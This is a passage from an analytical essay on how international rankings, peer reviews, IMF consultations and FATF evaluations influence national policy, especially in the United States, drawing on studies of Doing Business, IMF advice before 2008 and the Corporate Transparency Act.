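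Until 2009 the State Department included a country in its trafficking report only if it had reliable information on at least a hundred cases there, and countries with fewer cases have less reason to pass a law. But the researchers' measures of each country's trafficking did not predict which countries legislated. They also adjusted for ratification of the UN's 2000 trafficking protocol, which requires its parties to make trafficking a crime. They acknowledge that their statistics cannot prove causation. I think the pattern across ratings makes some effect likely, though probably a smaller one than the table suggests.

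Embarrassment alone may not explain the effect. Since 2004 American law has tied the ratings to foreign aid, although the United States has rarely imposed the sanctions. Kelley and Simmons found that aid by itself had little effect, and that countries that received none also responded to the report. Still, the United States could do every government on the list many other favours. Kelley and Simmons argue that a rating's influence depends on the status of whoever issues it, so the results offer little evidence about what would happen if a weaker body rated the United States.

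The World Bank's *Doing Business* report is a closer test, since an international body compiled it. The Bank published data on business regulation for several years before it began to rank every country in 2006. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) used this change to separate the effect of the ranking from that of the data. It found that, across 134 countries, the cost of starting a business fell by about 5% more than the existing trend predicted, and the number of procedures by about 2% more. The time and capital required showed no clear break from the trend. The results for cost and procedures pass only a lenient statistical test. However, the Bank introduced its ratings gradually, which would make any break in 2006 harder to detect.

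Governments behaved as if the World Bank's Doing Business ranking mattered. Vladimir Putin set a target of moving Russia from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. By 2015 more than 50 countries, including Russia and the United Kingdom, had committees that used the Bank's data to plan reforms. Countries with committees made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places between 2007 and 2014, while the others made 1.2 a year and fell 13 places. The committees may not have caused the difference, since a government that sets one up probably cares about the ranking already. The list of countries with committees did not include the United States or China.

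Doshi and colleagues also tested whether governments are right to think that investors notice the *Doing Business* rankings. They described an unnamed emerging economy, with figures taken from India, to 150 American investment professionals. Some were told that it ranked 30th, some that it ranked 130th, and some were not told its rank. On a seven-point scale of how likely they were to recommend investing, the group that saw 30th place scored 1.1 points higher than the group that saw 130th, but only 0.15 points higher than the group that saw no rank, a gap that chance could explain. So the ranking mattered mainly when it was bad, at least among people who knew only four other facts about the country, far fewer than investors know about the United States.

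Rankings can also produce reforms that exist only on paper. Other researchers compared the World Bank's scores, which it based on formal laws, with surveys of firms and found the two largely unrelated. A powerful state that dislikes its position can also try to change the ranking instead of its laws. In 2021 the World Bank abandoned *Doing Business* after the law firm it had hired to investigate, WilmerHale, found that staff had altered data to improve China's place in the 2018 edition. Chinese officials had complained to the Bank's leaders about the country's rank.

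### What officials say about peer pressure

Peer reviews happen largely in closed meetings, so Valentina Carraro, Thomas Conzelmann and Hortense Jongen surveyed and interviewed people who took part in five different reviews. FASoS Research's *Open access article published in ‘Cooperation and Conflict’* explains that they began by asking why some states adopt policies under peer pressure and others do not. Participants in all five reviews reported pressure from peers and from the public, but to different degrees. Neither the subject of the review nor the organisation that ran it explained the differences.

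Related studies examine whether participants accept a review as legitimate. *The authority of peer reviews among states in the global governance* (Jongen, 2018) compares three anti-corruption reviews, including the OECD's on foreign bribery. In *Leaving the Doors Open or Keeping them Closed?*, Carraro and Jongen used a survey and 43 interviews to study how openness affects the authority of two UN reviews. They treat authority as a belief among participants, and as something a review needs before it can have any effect.

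Goes and Chapman cite a survey of 1,784 officials, who cared most about whether outside assessments of their countries' performance offered practical solutions to national problems. Impressing investors and donors was at best a secondary consideration. This is encouraging for bodies without leverage, but the staff of international organisations are less optimistic. In a survey experiment, more than 900 officials from 35 such organisations judged that enforcement with real consequences, along with fair decision-making, produces more compliance than stronger monitoring or expert knowledge.

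The officials may overrate enforcement. Governments fully completed only 33% of IMF loan programmes between 1980 and 2015, although the IMF could stop the loan payments.

All these answers come from people with a stake in the process. Delegates who spend weeks each year on a review have reason to think it matters, and few officials will admit to a researcher that they changed a law because foreign criticism embarrassed them.

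### How Americans respond to criticism from abroad

If advice works by giving citizens something to use against their government, it must first change what some of them think. Survey experiments test this step. Researchers describe the same policy to all participants but tell a randomly chosen group that, for example, a foreign government has condemned it. Because the group is chosen at random, any large difference between the groups' answers must come from the criticism.

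The Paris Agreement on climate change is a good subject for experiments on public opinion because it relies on social pressure for enforcement. Tingley and Tomz, in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*, ran several experiments on national samples of Americans. Criticism from foreign countries increased public support for complying with the agreement. The effect was larger when the United States had kept part of its promise than when it had done nothing or kept all of it. A government could reduce the effect by answering its critics, and criticism from allies was not significantly more persuasive than criticism from other countries. Democrats responded more than Republicans.

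The critics in these experiments were states, and an international body might be more or less persuasive. Some evidence comes from research on war. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Joseph Grieco and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical military intervention. Support was higher when an international organisation endorsed it, but the increase depended on how much respondents trusted the president and how highly they valued the organisation. This fits the idea behind Fang's model of the Iraq debate, that citizens use an international body to check a leader whose motives they cannot see.

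An experiment on torture had a different result. In *International Law, Constitutional Law, and Public Support for Torture* (Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg, 2016), a bare majority of the Americans in the control group supported using torture. Other respondents read an argument that torture violates international law, or that it violates the constitution. Neither argument reduced support by a statistically significant amount.

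An experiment can miss a real effect. If it puts 500 people in each group and about half of them support a policy, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to six percentage points, so a real effect of two or three points would usually not be statistically significant. In the torture study, the argument from Americans' own constitution failed as well, so the foreign origin of a rule was probably not the main obstacle.

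Perhaps people's views on torture are more settled than their views on a climate target. The audience at home matters too. Clark's *Naming and shaming can be effective to get countries to act* describes research on criticism under the Paris Agreement by Astrid Dannenberg, Marcel Lumkowsky and colleagues, who emphasize a country's political institutions and how concerned its public already is. If so, criticism would work best where citizens already want the policy and can influence their government.

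### Criticism that backfires

Criticism can also strengthen the policy it targets. Snyder (2019), in *Backlash against human rights shaming*, argues that shaming by cultural outsiders is likely to provoke anger, denial and resistance. People can hear it as contempt for their whole group, and may then defend a practice they would otherwise have questioned.

Snyder's argument is theoretical, but there is experimental evidence of backlash in China. Jamie Gruffydd-Jones's *Citizens and Condemnation* (2019) combined a survey experiment with responses to a separate survey that was under way when President Obama met the Dalai Lama in 2011. It found that American pressure could make Chinese respondents more satisfied with their country's human rights record. Gruffydd-Jones argues that authoritarian governments know this and therefore publicise criticism from rivals.

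Government control of the news makes it harder to predict from experiments what effect advice will have. Researchers choose which criticism their participants read, but in China the government largely makes that choice for the public, and it can pass on a hostile speech from Washington while keeping a careful report by a technical body out of the news. An experiment could show that the report persuades Chinese readers, yet the report could have little effect on Chinese opinion because hardly anyone would see it.

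Researchers sometimes call any disappointing result a backlash, so it helps to see what would count as one. Suppose that 52% of Norlanders in a control group want the government to publish ship inspection results. Each of the other groups reads something different first:

| What the group read | Support for publication |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% |
| Criticism from the maritime council | 60% |
| The council's criticism and the ministry's reply | 53% |
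| The same criticism from a rival shipping nation | 43% |

Only the rival's criticism caused a backlash, pushing support well below its level among people who read nothing. The ministry's reply cancelled the council's effect. If replies cancel the effect, the council could prepare an answer to the ministry's likely objections. If the backlash depends on who makes the argument, the council would do better to get Norland's sailors to make it.

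Measures with real leverage can also cause resentment. Clark describes a separate paper by the same researchers on using trade measures to enforce climate policy. Respondents in some countries considered these measures legitimate and useful, but those in others considered them less legitimate and a greater risk to international cooperation.

### From average countries to a dominant one

Even a perfect study of many countries would reveal little about the most powerful one. If advice raised the chance of reform by four percentage points in 79 countries and by nothing in the 80th, the average effect would be 3.95 points, and no study of that size could distinguish this from four. Adding the United States to the sample would therefore not help much. Researchers could examine whether the effect shrinks as countries become more powerful, but they would have few strong states to compare, and strong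 states also differ from weak ones in wealth, expertise and need for loans.

Opinion experiments avoid this problem by studying Americans directly, but they don't show whether a change in opinion leads to a law. Everyone in the treatment group reads the criticism, whereas most voters never hear of an international report. If criticism moves support by eight points among its readers and one voter in ten reads it, national opinion moves by less than one point. The effect may also depend on which party is in power, because Democrats were the more receptive group in Tingley and Tomz's experiments and a Republican administration does not depend on their votes. The United States left the Paris Agreement in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026, each time after the presidency had changed parties.

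Governments also seem to behave better before a review, an effect that a study of their behaviour afterwards would miss. In Scholars Strategy Network's *How to Make Oversight by International Institutions More Effective in National Debates*, the political scientist Martin Edwards reports that countries are less likely to impose trade restrictions in the years before a review by the World Trade Organization. The organisation can also authorise retaliation in trade disputes, so the reviews may not be the only reason.

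Better data on what advisers recommend would help. *Progressive Rhetoric, Regressive Reality* (Kentikelenis 2025) examined the tax advice in the IMF's surveillance reports on 125 countries. Matching such advice to later tax laws would extend Goes and Chapman's approach well beyond oil and mining, and to some countries that do not expect to borrow from the IMF.

Researchers can also look for an international body's advice in a dominant state's domestic debate. Edwards did this for the American dispute over the debt ceiling in 2011, when Congress nearly stopped the government from borrowing to pay its bills. The IMF's advice should have been relevant, but Edwards found little evidence of it in congressional debates, White House statements or press coverage.

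## The IMF's advice to the United States

The United States is the IMF's largest shareholder and does not borrow from it today. The IMF lists only two lending arrangements with the country since 1945. Any influence the IMF has on American policy must therefore come through the advice its economists give American officials. There is unusually good evidence on what this advice achieves, because the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, an in-house watchdog, has repeatedly asked officials and IMF staff about it.

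### From the first meeting to the published report

The 2026 Article IV consultation took ten weeks. According to the IMF's *United States 2026 Article IV Consultation* (2026), twelve economists led by Nigel Chalk met American government agencies between 20 January and 2 February, and also spoke to businesses and think tanks. Shannon Ding, who represents the United States on the IMF's Executive Board, attended some of the meetings.

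On 25 February Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, joined the closing meetings with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell. In the IMF's *Mission Concluding Statement* (2026), staff gave their preliminary findings and noted that the Board might not share them. Reporters received the statement in advance, and Georgieva and Chalk presented it the same day, as the IMF's *Press Briefing Transcript* (2026) records. The IMF did not hold a press conference after a mission to the United States until 2007.

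Staff finished their report on 17 March. The Board discussed it on 1 April, 35 days after the closing meetings and within the usual limit of 65. The IMF published the report the next day, with a summary of the Board's views and a reply from Ding. Most chapters end with a section titled "Authorities' views", in which staff set out the administration's position, so readers can see where the two disagree.

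This procedure almost guarantees the first two steps of uptake, since officials hear the advice and answer it on the record. It does not require anyone to cite the advice at home, adopt it or keep to it.

### What officials wanted and what staff offered

For a 2010 evaluation, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office sent questionnaires to the finance ministries and central banks of 30 advanced economies. It received 50 replies from 28 of them, and 71 from IMF staff who worked on these countries. The evaluators reported results for the G7 separately, and those figures combine the United States with Japan, Germany, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Canada.

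The questionnaire listed ten things the IMF might do for a country. Officials said how far they had wanted each one over the previous two years, and staff said how far they had aimed to provide it:

| Role for the IMF in G7 countries | Officials who wanted it | Staff who aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| A good exchange of views | 92% | 93% |
| An independent assessment of the economy | 85% | 93% |
| Help with international policy coordination | 46% | 96% |
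| Help in developing policy frameworks | 38% | 78% |
| Presenting the country's economy to other countries and markets | 23% | 83% |
| Building agreement on policy outside government | 17% | 62% |

The G7 countries had only fourteen questionnaires between them, and most of these percentages are consistent with thirteen replies, so the 46% is probably six institutions out of thirteen. One different answer would have changed that figure by eight percentage points, but closing the gap with the staff would have taken six or seven.

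Policy coordination includes analysing spillovers, the effects of one country's policies on others. A dominant state arguably needs an outside adviser most for this analysis, since its own economists have little reason to count costs that fall abroad. But one senior IMF staff member reported that a large country's finance ministry had made clear that it cared only about spillovers from the rest of the world into its own economy.

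Despite all this, 77% of the G7 officials said that their dealings with the IMF in 2007 and 2008 had been effective. The evaluators explained that officials gave little weight to work they had not wanted and a lot of weight to the two services they had wanted, which the IMF performed well. An index of effectiveness is 81% for those two services alone and 51% for all the roles.

The 77% measures satisfaction with a conversation. The staff had been trying to do more, and they were much less satisfied. Only 45% of those working on G7 countries thought the interactions of 2007 and 2008 had been effective, and only 22% thought so of 2001 to 2008 as a whole.

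The evaluators heard two explanations for the officials' lack of interest in the rest. Large countries may not want outsiders present when they make policy, or the IMF's work may not have been good enough to justify including the IMF.

A study of Canada by the academic Bessma Momani, which the evaluators summarised, helps to separate the two. Momani interviewed Canadian finance officials about the consultations from 1999 to 2005. Canada is not a dominant power, and its officials were generally open to IMF advice. They thought the staff were competent and valued the consultation as the best outside check on their own analysis. But they thought the staff rarely compared Canada with other countries and told them nothing really new. They found the OECD's advice more usable.

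American pride cannot fully explain the IMF's lack of influence in Washington if a receptive ministry in Ottawa also learned nothing new. The US government employs far more economists than Canada's, and one IMF mission chief told the evaluators that it is hard to add anything when the other side has thirty or forty economists of the IMF's standard. Officials may be reluctant to credit foreign advisers, but one in a smaller advanced economy did credit the IMF. When a weakness in that country's regulation came to light during an IMF visit, the staff persuaded the government to act quickly and suggested legislation.

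### Why the IMF did not warn Washington before 2008

The IMF's most serious failure with the United States came in the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when its staff broadly agreed with American officials that the country's financial system was sound. An outside warning could have been very valuable. In 2011 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office tried to establish why the staff had agreed.

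The evaluators put much of the blame on groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to work within shared assumptions without questioning them. Most IMF staff were macroeconomists, and they believed that market discipline would keep banks out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. Their main models included money and asset markets only in a rudimentary form. Staff did expect global trade imbalances to cause a disorderly fall in the dollar, and the evaluators thought this expectation led them to overlook evidence of other risks.

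Staff also deferred to the people they were supposed to assess. American regulators had better access to bank data and employed many highly qualified economists, and IMF staff felt uncomfortable contradicting them. The evaluators described the staff as sometimes "in awe" of the authorities in advanced economies, and suggested that this might be intellectual capture.

Lack of data was not a core reason for the failure. In April 2008 IMF staff estimated the losses in the financial system with no more access to information than before. Some of the dangers had appeared earlier in the IMF's own *Global Financial Stability Report*, but they were never raised in the consultations with the largest financial centres. In a separate survey, almost half of the staff in the departments that advise individual countries said they seldom or never used that report.

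Self-censorship is harder to measure. Staff and managers told the evaluators that American officials had not openly pressed them to change their messages. Officials in some other large countries had done so, and one staff member described the closing meetings there as negotiations over wording. But many staff believed they could criticise the largest shareholders only so far. "You're owned by these governments," one said. They expected their managers to side with the government in a dispute, and they knew of a few cases in which governments had asked the IMF to replace mission members.

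In the 2010 survey, more than half of the staff working on advanced economies agreed that the wish to preserve good relations had made their assessments too cautious. Nearly half said their superiors had not supported them enough when tensions arose.

Groupthink and self-censorship can both result in a report without a warning, but they call for different remedies. The evaluators concluded that political constraints, with the possible exception of self-censorship, had not been a major factor before the crisis, though they acknowledged that their ranking of the causes was subjective. If they are right, stronger protection for outspoken staff would have done little good in 2006, because few staff had a dissenting view to express. More banking specialists, or more economists from outside the IMF's usual circle, might have helped more.

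The deference also undermined the IMF's independent assessment, which G7 officials wanted more than anything except good conversation. IMF staff based much of their confidence in American finance on the views of American officials, so when they told those officials that the system was sound, they were mostly repeating the officials' own opinion.

### The review that the United States avoided

The Financial Sector Assessment Program is the IMF's detailed examination of a country's banks, markets and regulators. According to one staff member, about thirty people work on an assessment for two to three months, while an Article IV team might have two or three financial specialists for two weeks.

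The assessments were voluntary, and for years the United States did not take part. In 2006 the evaluators suggested naming and shaming the important countries that had not volunteered. By the 2010 evaluation, the United States was the only one of the 30 advanced economies that had not been assessed, although the IMF had scheduled an assessment. Officials from smaller countries complained about the omission and asked why the IMF had not spoken more plainly about large countries whose financial policies affected everyone else.

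Before the financial crisis, embarrassment had not been enough to make the United States agree to an assessment. In November 2008 the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, committed all their countries to one. The United States therefore made its public commitment alongside its main rival, after the failure of its own banks had made it hard to argue that it had nothing to learn.

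The IMF published its first assessment of the United States at the end of July 2010, about a week after President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform of financial regulation after the crisis. The finished report therefore cannot have caused the law, which followed a plan the Treasury had published in June 2009. But IMF staff talked to regulators while Congress was still writing the law, and may have influenced some details.

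The assessment of 2019–20 is a better test, because the 2026 consultation includes a list of its 25 key recommendations and what has happened to each. The entries for four of them are blank, and four others say that nothing has changed or that there have been no material developments. Some of the remaining entries look like successes until one asks what would have happened without the IMF:

| Recommendation | What had happened by March 2026 | Did the assessment cause it? |
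|---|---|---|
| Finish three market reforms, including new capital rules for securities dealers | Regulators finished all three | Unlikely, since all three were already under way |
| Give the futures regulator more resources | Congress approved money seven times | Unlikely, since the dates are those of general spending laws |
| Develop a capital rule for insurance groups close to a proposed international standard | The United States kept its own method, and international supervisors accepted it as a basis for the standard in December 2024 | No, the international supervisors moved towards the United States |
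| Run joint stress tests of all the main clearing houses | One regulator ran its own tests, but the agencies ran no joint ones | No |
| Close gaps in data on short-term lending | A federal office began collecting the missing data in December 2024 | Possibly |

The IMF addressed four of the 25 recommendations to Congress. Three of these have blank entries, and staff left the fourth, on company ownership, to the Financial Action Task Force's reviewers. This makes sense because IMF economists spend weeks with regulators and Treasury officials, who can change rules themselves but cannot pass laws. The IMF plans another assessment of the United States, and in April 2026 the Board urged American officials to use it for a comprehensive review of how they oversee the financial system.

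### Budget advice that changed direction

American officials have sometimes had good reason to ignore the IMF. In December 2025 the IMF's evaluators published a study of its budget advice from 2008 to 2023. A background paper for the study, *IMF Fiscal Policy Advice to Advanced Economies* (Cohen-Setton and Montiel, 2025), credits the IMF with adapting quickly to the financial crisis. Before 2008 the IMF had generally told rich countries to keep debt low and rely on their central banks to deal with recessions. By November 2008 it was calling on governments to raise spending or cut taxes by about 2% of GDP.

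The IMF then changed its advice too early. By 2011 it was recommending deficit cuts in all the major advanced economies, including those that could borrow very cheaply. In September of that year it warned that the credibility of the United States and Japan "could suddenly weaken". Their economies were still operating well below capacity, and central banks had little room to offset the effect of deficit cuts by lowering interest rates. Cohen-Setton and Montiel conclude that simultaneous cuts in many countries contributed to slow recoveries. In 2013 the IMF's chief economist, Olivier Blanchard, and his colleague Daniel Leigh showed that staff had underestimated how much such cuts reduce output.

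A government that adopted the IMF's 2011 advice at once would have scored well on a measure of uptake, but it would probably have slowed its own recovery. Measures of influence therefore need a separate check on whether the advice was right. This record also gives finance ministries reasonable grounds to wait before acting on the IMF's next report.

Cohen-Setton and Montiel also criticise staff for often settling on a few favourite measures, when politicians would find it more useful to have a range of options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. They say staff are right to concentrate on protecting the poorest, but could have more influence by also considering how reforms affect people on middle incomes, whose sense of fairness often decides whether a reform survives. The main report, the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Advice on Fiscal Policy* (2025), adds that the direction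 of advice to rich countries was generally clear, but that staff did not always specify how large a change they recommended or contrast their advice with the government's own view. Georgieva wrote in the IMF's *Statement by the Managing Director* (2025) that she largely agreed with the evaluation.

### Tariffs, debt and AI in 2026

In the 2026 consultation, IMF staff wanted the United States to improve its budget balance by around 4% of GDP, because they expected general government debt to rise from 124% of GDP in 2025 to more than 140% by 2031. They argued that the government could not achieve this by trimming its ordinary spending programmes and would have to raise more revenue and rein in spending on Social Security and Medicare, the pension and health programmes for older people.

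IMF staff estimated that the tariff increases would lower American output by 0.6% in 2026–27 and had raised consumer prices by about half a percent by the end of 2025. Georgieva said that the economy would have done even better without the tariffs, according to Newsday. Staff also discussed the effects on other countries, and expected Canada, China and Mexico to suffer most. Fewer than half of the G7 officials had said they wanted this kind of spillover analysis.

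IMF staff presented their advice as a better way to reach the administration's own goals. Their alternative package included a 10% federal consumption tax, more generous support for poor families and the reversal of a decade of tariff increases. In their simulations, the package left output almost 3% higher over the medium term and public debt lower by 36% of GDP by 2034. This approach was more tactful than listing faults, but the IMF had recommended many of the measures before, including the consumption tax and the closing of tax loopholes for investors.

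In a written reply, Ding and her adviser thanked the team for its analysis and agreed that the economy had performed well, which they credited to President Trump's agenda. They "strongly disagree[d]" that his tax and tariff policies could increase poverty, and wrote that fears of inflation from the tariffs had not come true.

The dispute over debt is largely a disagreement about future growth. IMF staff expected federal debt held by the public to reach about 114% of GDP in 2033, while the administration expected it to be well below 100% in 2034. The administration assumed that growth would average 3% a year over the next decade, while the IMF forecast that it would slow from 2.5% in 2026 to 1.8% by 2030. A government that believes its own forecast has no reason to accept the IMF's remedy, and the IMF cannot yet prove that forecast wrong.

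In its reply, the US government also cited the IMF's authority to support a policy it had already adopted. Ding and her adviser wrote that, "as staff note", the United States had taken important steps to clarify the rules for cryptocurrencies. IMF staff had welcomed the clarity, but had also warned about money laundering, financial instability and unfinished supervision.

AI appears in the report mainly as an economic force. IMF staff calculated that investment in technology, of which AI is only a part, added about half a percentage point to growth in 2025. They thought most of this was a return to the previous trend in software spending, and that data centres were still small relative to the economy. They also warned that share prices could fall sharply if the expected productivity gains did not arrive, because large technology firms made up about a third of the stock market's value.

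The staff came closest to AI policy when they discussed chips. The administration had relaxed export restrictions for certain semiconductor companies in return for 25% of the revenue from the sales. The staff objected that deals with individual firms distort the economy, but did not discuss what the chips might allow other countries to build. The main text contains no advice on testing or supervising AI models, which is outside the IMF's usual field. As a result, a thorough regular review of American economic policy does not address whether AI is safe.

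The 2026 report also includes a scorecard of earlier advice to the United States, in eight groups:

- On four groups, covering support for workers, tax reform, the safety net and bank regulation, staff recorded "little progress". Congress had also cut funding for food assistance and for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes.
- The government had raised tariffs when the IMF had asked it to lower them.
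- The budget deficit remained far from the surplus that staff had recommended.
- The Federal Reserve waited until September 2024 to cut interest rates, close to the IMF's advice to wait until at least late 2024.
- Regulators had made several changes to protect the market for government bonds.

Even the last item is a weaker success than it looks. IMF staff counted stricter rules for money-market funds as progress, but the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, had adopted them in July 2023. In a list that includes advice from its 2024 consultation, the IMF suggested "gates" that stop investors from withdrawing money in a panic. The 2023 rules instead removed money-market funds' power to suspend withdrawals.

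### An unfinished review of the IMF's own methods

The IMF reviews its surveillance every few years. In the 2021 review, it told staff to pay more attention to long-term problems such as climate change and ageing populations. The next one, the Comprehensive Surveillance Review, was still under way in April 2026, according to *IEO’s fiscal policy evaluation highlights serious flaws in IMF surveillance* (2026) by the Bretton Woods Project, a group that campaigns for reform of the IMF and the World Bank. The group reports that the evaluators meant their study of budget advice to feed into this review.

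Traction is on the review's agenda again. The Atlantic Council commentary notes that a 2012 decision already entitles and obliges the IMF to identify how a large economy's policies affect other countries, and argues that the larger members have still not paid enough attention to its advice. The 2026 consultation supports this view. IMF staff used their legal authority to discuss spillovers, and American officials defended their tariffs. A new procedure for the staff would not by itself give those officials a reason to listen.

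### The best case for IMF influence

The largest possible example of IMF influence on the United States is the stimulus of 2008 and 2009. Cohen-Setton and Montiel credit the IMF with helping to broker the G20's agreement to stimulus in November 2008, and the United States passed a very large package in February 2009. But Congress had already passed a smaller one in February 2008, two months before the IMF's economists began to prepare their change of position, and Barack Obama had campaigned for another. The IMF may have influenced more reluctant governments, but the United States would almost certainly have acted without it.

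The Federal Reserve's decision to wait until September 2024 before cutting rates is no better as evidence of the IMF's influence. The Fed's economists were watching the same inflation figures as the IMF and had their own reasons to wait.

The new data collection on short-term lending is the strongest candidate for a US change prompted by the IMF's advice. In the repo market, financial firms borrow cash for short periods and hand over securities, often government bonds, as collateral. Regulators had data on most of this market, but not on the loans that firms arrange directly with each other without a clearing house. The IMF's 2019–20 assessment recommended that the Office of Financial Research, part of the Treasury, do more to close the gaps in the data. The office later made a rule requiring large firms to report these loans every day. Collection began in December 2024 and expanded in July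 2025.

The recommendation met every step of uptake except the third. Officials heard it, responded to it and adopted it, but the IMF's account gives no sign that anybody used it in a domestic argument. The rule also survived a change of president, even though the new administration was freezing or delaying many other financial rules.

The evidence that the data collection depended on the IMF's advice is much weaker. The IMF asked the office to "intensify" its efforts, so the work must already have started. American officials had run a pilot survey of these loans in 2015, several years before the recommendation. In September 2019 repo rates jumped and the Federal Reserve had to step in, which gave regulators a stronger reason to want the data than any foreign report. There is also no obvious sign that the IMF sped up the work, since about five years passed between its assessment and the first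 collection.

The IMF may still have helped officials defend the project against firms that did not want to report. American agencies publish their proposed rules, the comments they receive and their reasons for the final version. If the IMF's recommendation had mattered, it would most likely appear in the office's published answers to the firms that objected.

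## Money-laundering reviews and the American company-ownership law

IMF staff left it to reviewers from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to follow up on one of the staff's recommendations to Congress, which concerned company ownership. The FATF had already given the United States its lowest possible grade on the subject in 2006. In 2021 Congress passed a law that did most of what the FATF wanted, which is probably the closest a peer review has come to changing the law of a dominant state. But in 2025 the Treasury exempted almost every company the law covered.

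In most American states, people can set up a company without telling the authorities who its "beneficial owner" is, meaning the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the paperwork. A criminal can move money through a shell company, which exists only on paper, and investigators who trace the money to the company may be unable to identify its owner. *Corporate Transparency* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes a money launderer linked to the Sinaloa drug cartel who used shell companies in Wyoming to disguise about $16.5 million in drug money.

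### How a mutual evaluation works

A mutual evaluation usually takes more than a year, according to *What to Know About the U.S. FATF Evaluation, and Why It Matters*, a guide by the FACT Coalition, an American campaign group that supports the ownership law. The government first sends the assessors details of its laws, institutions and enforcement. The assessors study these, then visit the country to question officials, police and private firms such as banks. Their draft goes through several rounds of review before the FATF's members adopt it at a plenary meeting. In the current round, according to FATF (2026), a wider network of reviewers then checks the report for quality and consistency, and the country gets a list of key actions with a deadline.

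Assessors grade countries in two ways. For technical compliance, they check the rules on paper and rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the 40 recommendations. For effectiveness, they judge results and rate each of 11 outcomes high, substantial, moderate or low. Both cover company ownership. Recommendation 24 requires countries to make sure that the authorities can find out who owns a company, and Immediate Outcome 5 covers how well countries stop criminals from misusing companies. A country that passes a good law can quickly earn a better technical grade, but its effectiveness grade normally stays the same until the next full evaluation.

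Countries with larger shortcomings go into "enhanced follow-up" and report back to the members more often. The United States was in enhanced follow-up after its 2016 evaluation, and FATF's *Anti-money laundering and counter-terrorist financing measures* (2024) was the seventh follow-up report on the country.

### A penalty that American banks carry out

The FATF cannot fine anyone, but it has leverage over many countries because it publishes lists of those with serious weaknesses. The milder "grey list" is officially called "jurisdictions under increased monitoring". The harsher list, of countries "subject to a call for action", contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

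Banks turn these lists into a penalty. When the FATF updated them in October 2026, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, told American financial institutions to take the changes into account, as Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports. In Myanmar's case, FinCEN advises American banks to run extra checks on the accounts they hold for the country's banks. A small country's banks need such accounts to make payments in dollars, so its government has a strong reason to get off the list. Bulgaria promised reforms in October 2023. By June 2026 the FATF judged that Bulgaria had substantially completed its action plan, and that October it took the country off the grey list.

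The FATF can grey-list its own members, as it did with Turkey in 2021 and South Africa in 2023. But the United States is in a different position because much of the penalty depends on American banks and regulators. Grey-listing would hurt the United States only if banks elsewhere treated ordinary dollar business as suspect, which would be expensive for them. The FACT Coalition argues that a poor evaluation could still make transactions with the United States more expensive to check.

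American officials have also had little reason to fear grey-listing, because the country's good grades have made it unlikely. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) rated the country high or substantial on eight of the 11 outcomes. *The US might deserve poor marks in FATF's fifth MER*, an article in the trade journal Money Laundering Bulletin, asks whether the United States will ever be grey-listed.

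### Ten years of criticism without a law

In April 2006, GAO reported to a Senate subcommittee that states collected very little information on who owned companies. The FATF made this known weakness a matter of international record in June, when it rated the United States non-compliant on company ownership.

In May 2008 Senator Carl Levin, who had pursued the subject for years, introduced a bill with Norm Coleman and Barack Obama that would have required states to collect ownership information. The bill's opening findings cited the FATF's criticism and its request that the United States fix the problem by July 2008, which showed that senators were using the rating in a domestic argument within two years. The bill failed, as did the new versions Levin introduced in 2009, 2011 and 2013. State officials who ran company registries, the American Bar Association and business groups opposed it.

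FATF assessors visited the United States in January and February 2016. In April, journalists published the Panama Papers, leaked files from a law firm that set up offshore companies. In May, the Treasury issued a rule requiring banks to identify the owners of companies that opened accounts, and the Obama administration sent Congress a draft law requiring companies to report their owners. The leak may explain why the administration announced both that month, but both plans predated it. The Treasury had been working on the bank rule since 2012, and the administration had promised at the 2013 G8 summit to seek a company-ownership law.

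The FATF published its evaluation on 1 December 2016. It again rated the United States non-compliant on Recommendation 24, and company ownership was the only one of the 11 outcomes on which the country scored low. In a blog post the same day, two senior Justice Department officials, Leslie Caldwell and Mary McCord, praised the good grades, used the worst one to ask Congress for a company-ownership law, and complained that nobody had introduced the administration's bill. The evaluation gave the department an argument for a law it already wanted.

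### What moved Congress

The House of Representatives passed the Corporate Transparency Act in October 2019 by 249 votes to 173, and passed it again in July 2020 as part of the annual defence bill. President Trump vetoed the final defence bill, mainly over social media law and the names of military bases. Congress overrode the veto, and the Act became law on 1 January 2021.

The FATF's grade can't by itself explain why Congress agreed to the company-ownership law in 2020 after refusing for more than a decade. The law's supporters cited the grade, but it had been "non-compliant" since 2006. Several other things had changed by 2020.

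Banks had a new reason to want a register after the Treasury's rule took effect in May 2018. The rule required them to ask company customers who their owners were, and a government database would let them check the answers. The main bank associations lobbied for the bill. Banks were still interested in 2026, when the Treasury's retreat removed a database they had hoped to use (Sanneh, 2026, *Beneficial ownership regime's demise removes tool for banks*). The FATF may have contributed indirectly, since it had also criticised American rules on identifying bank customers. If that criticism helped produce the bank rule, it also helped create the domestic constituency that later pushed the law through. Nobody has shown that the criticism influenced the rule, but the Treasury's files on it would be a good place to look.

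Police and prosecutors supplied the cases. Caldwell and McCord wrote that investigators could often find a company's true owner, but it took a lot of time and money. Prosecutors could make this argument from their own work without help from an international body.

Another leak, the FinCEN Files, came out in September 2020 and showed that banks had processed payments they reported as suspicious. The House had already voted for the Act twice by then, so the leak can at most have helped in the final negotiations. Small-business lobbyists opposed the law to the end, so its sponsors attached it to a defence bill that Congress passes every year. Many members who voted to override the veto were probably thinking about the armed forces.

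Two parts of the Act suggest the FATF's influence. The last of its five stated reasons for a federal law is to bring the United States into compliance with international standards against money laundering. The Act also defines a beneficial owner as anyone who controls a company or owns at least 25% of it, and the FATF's standard gives 25% as an example of a threshold. The shared figure is weak evidence of copying, since the Treasury's bank rule and European law already used similar figures.

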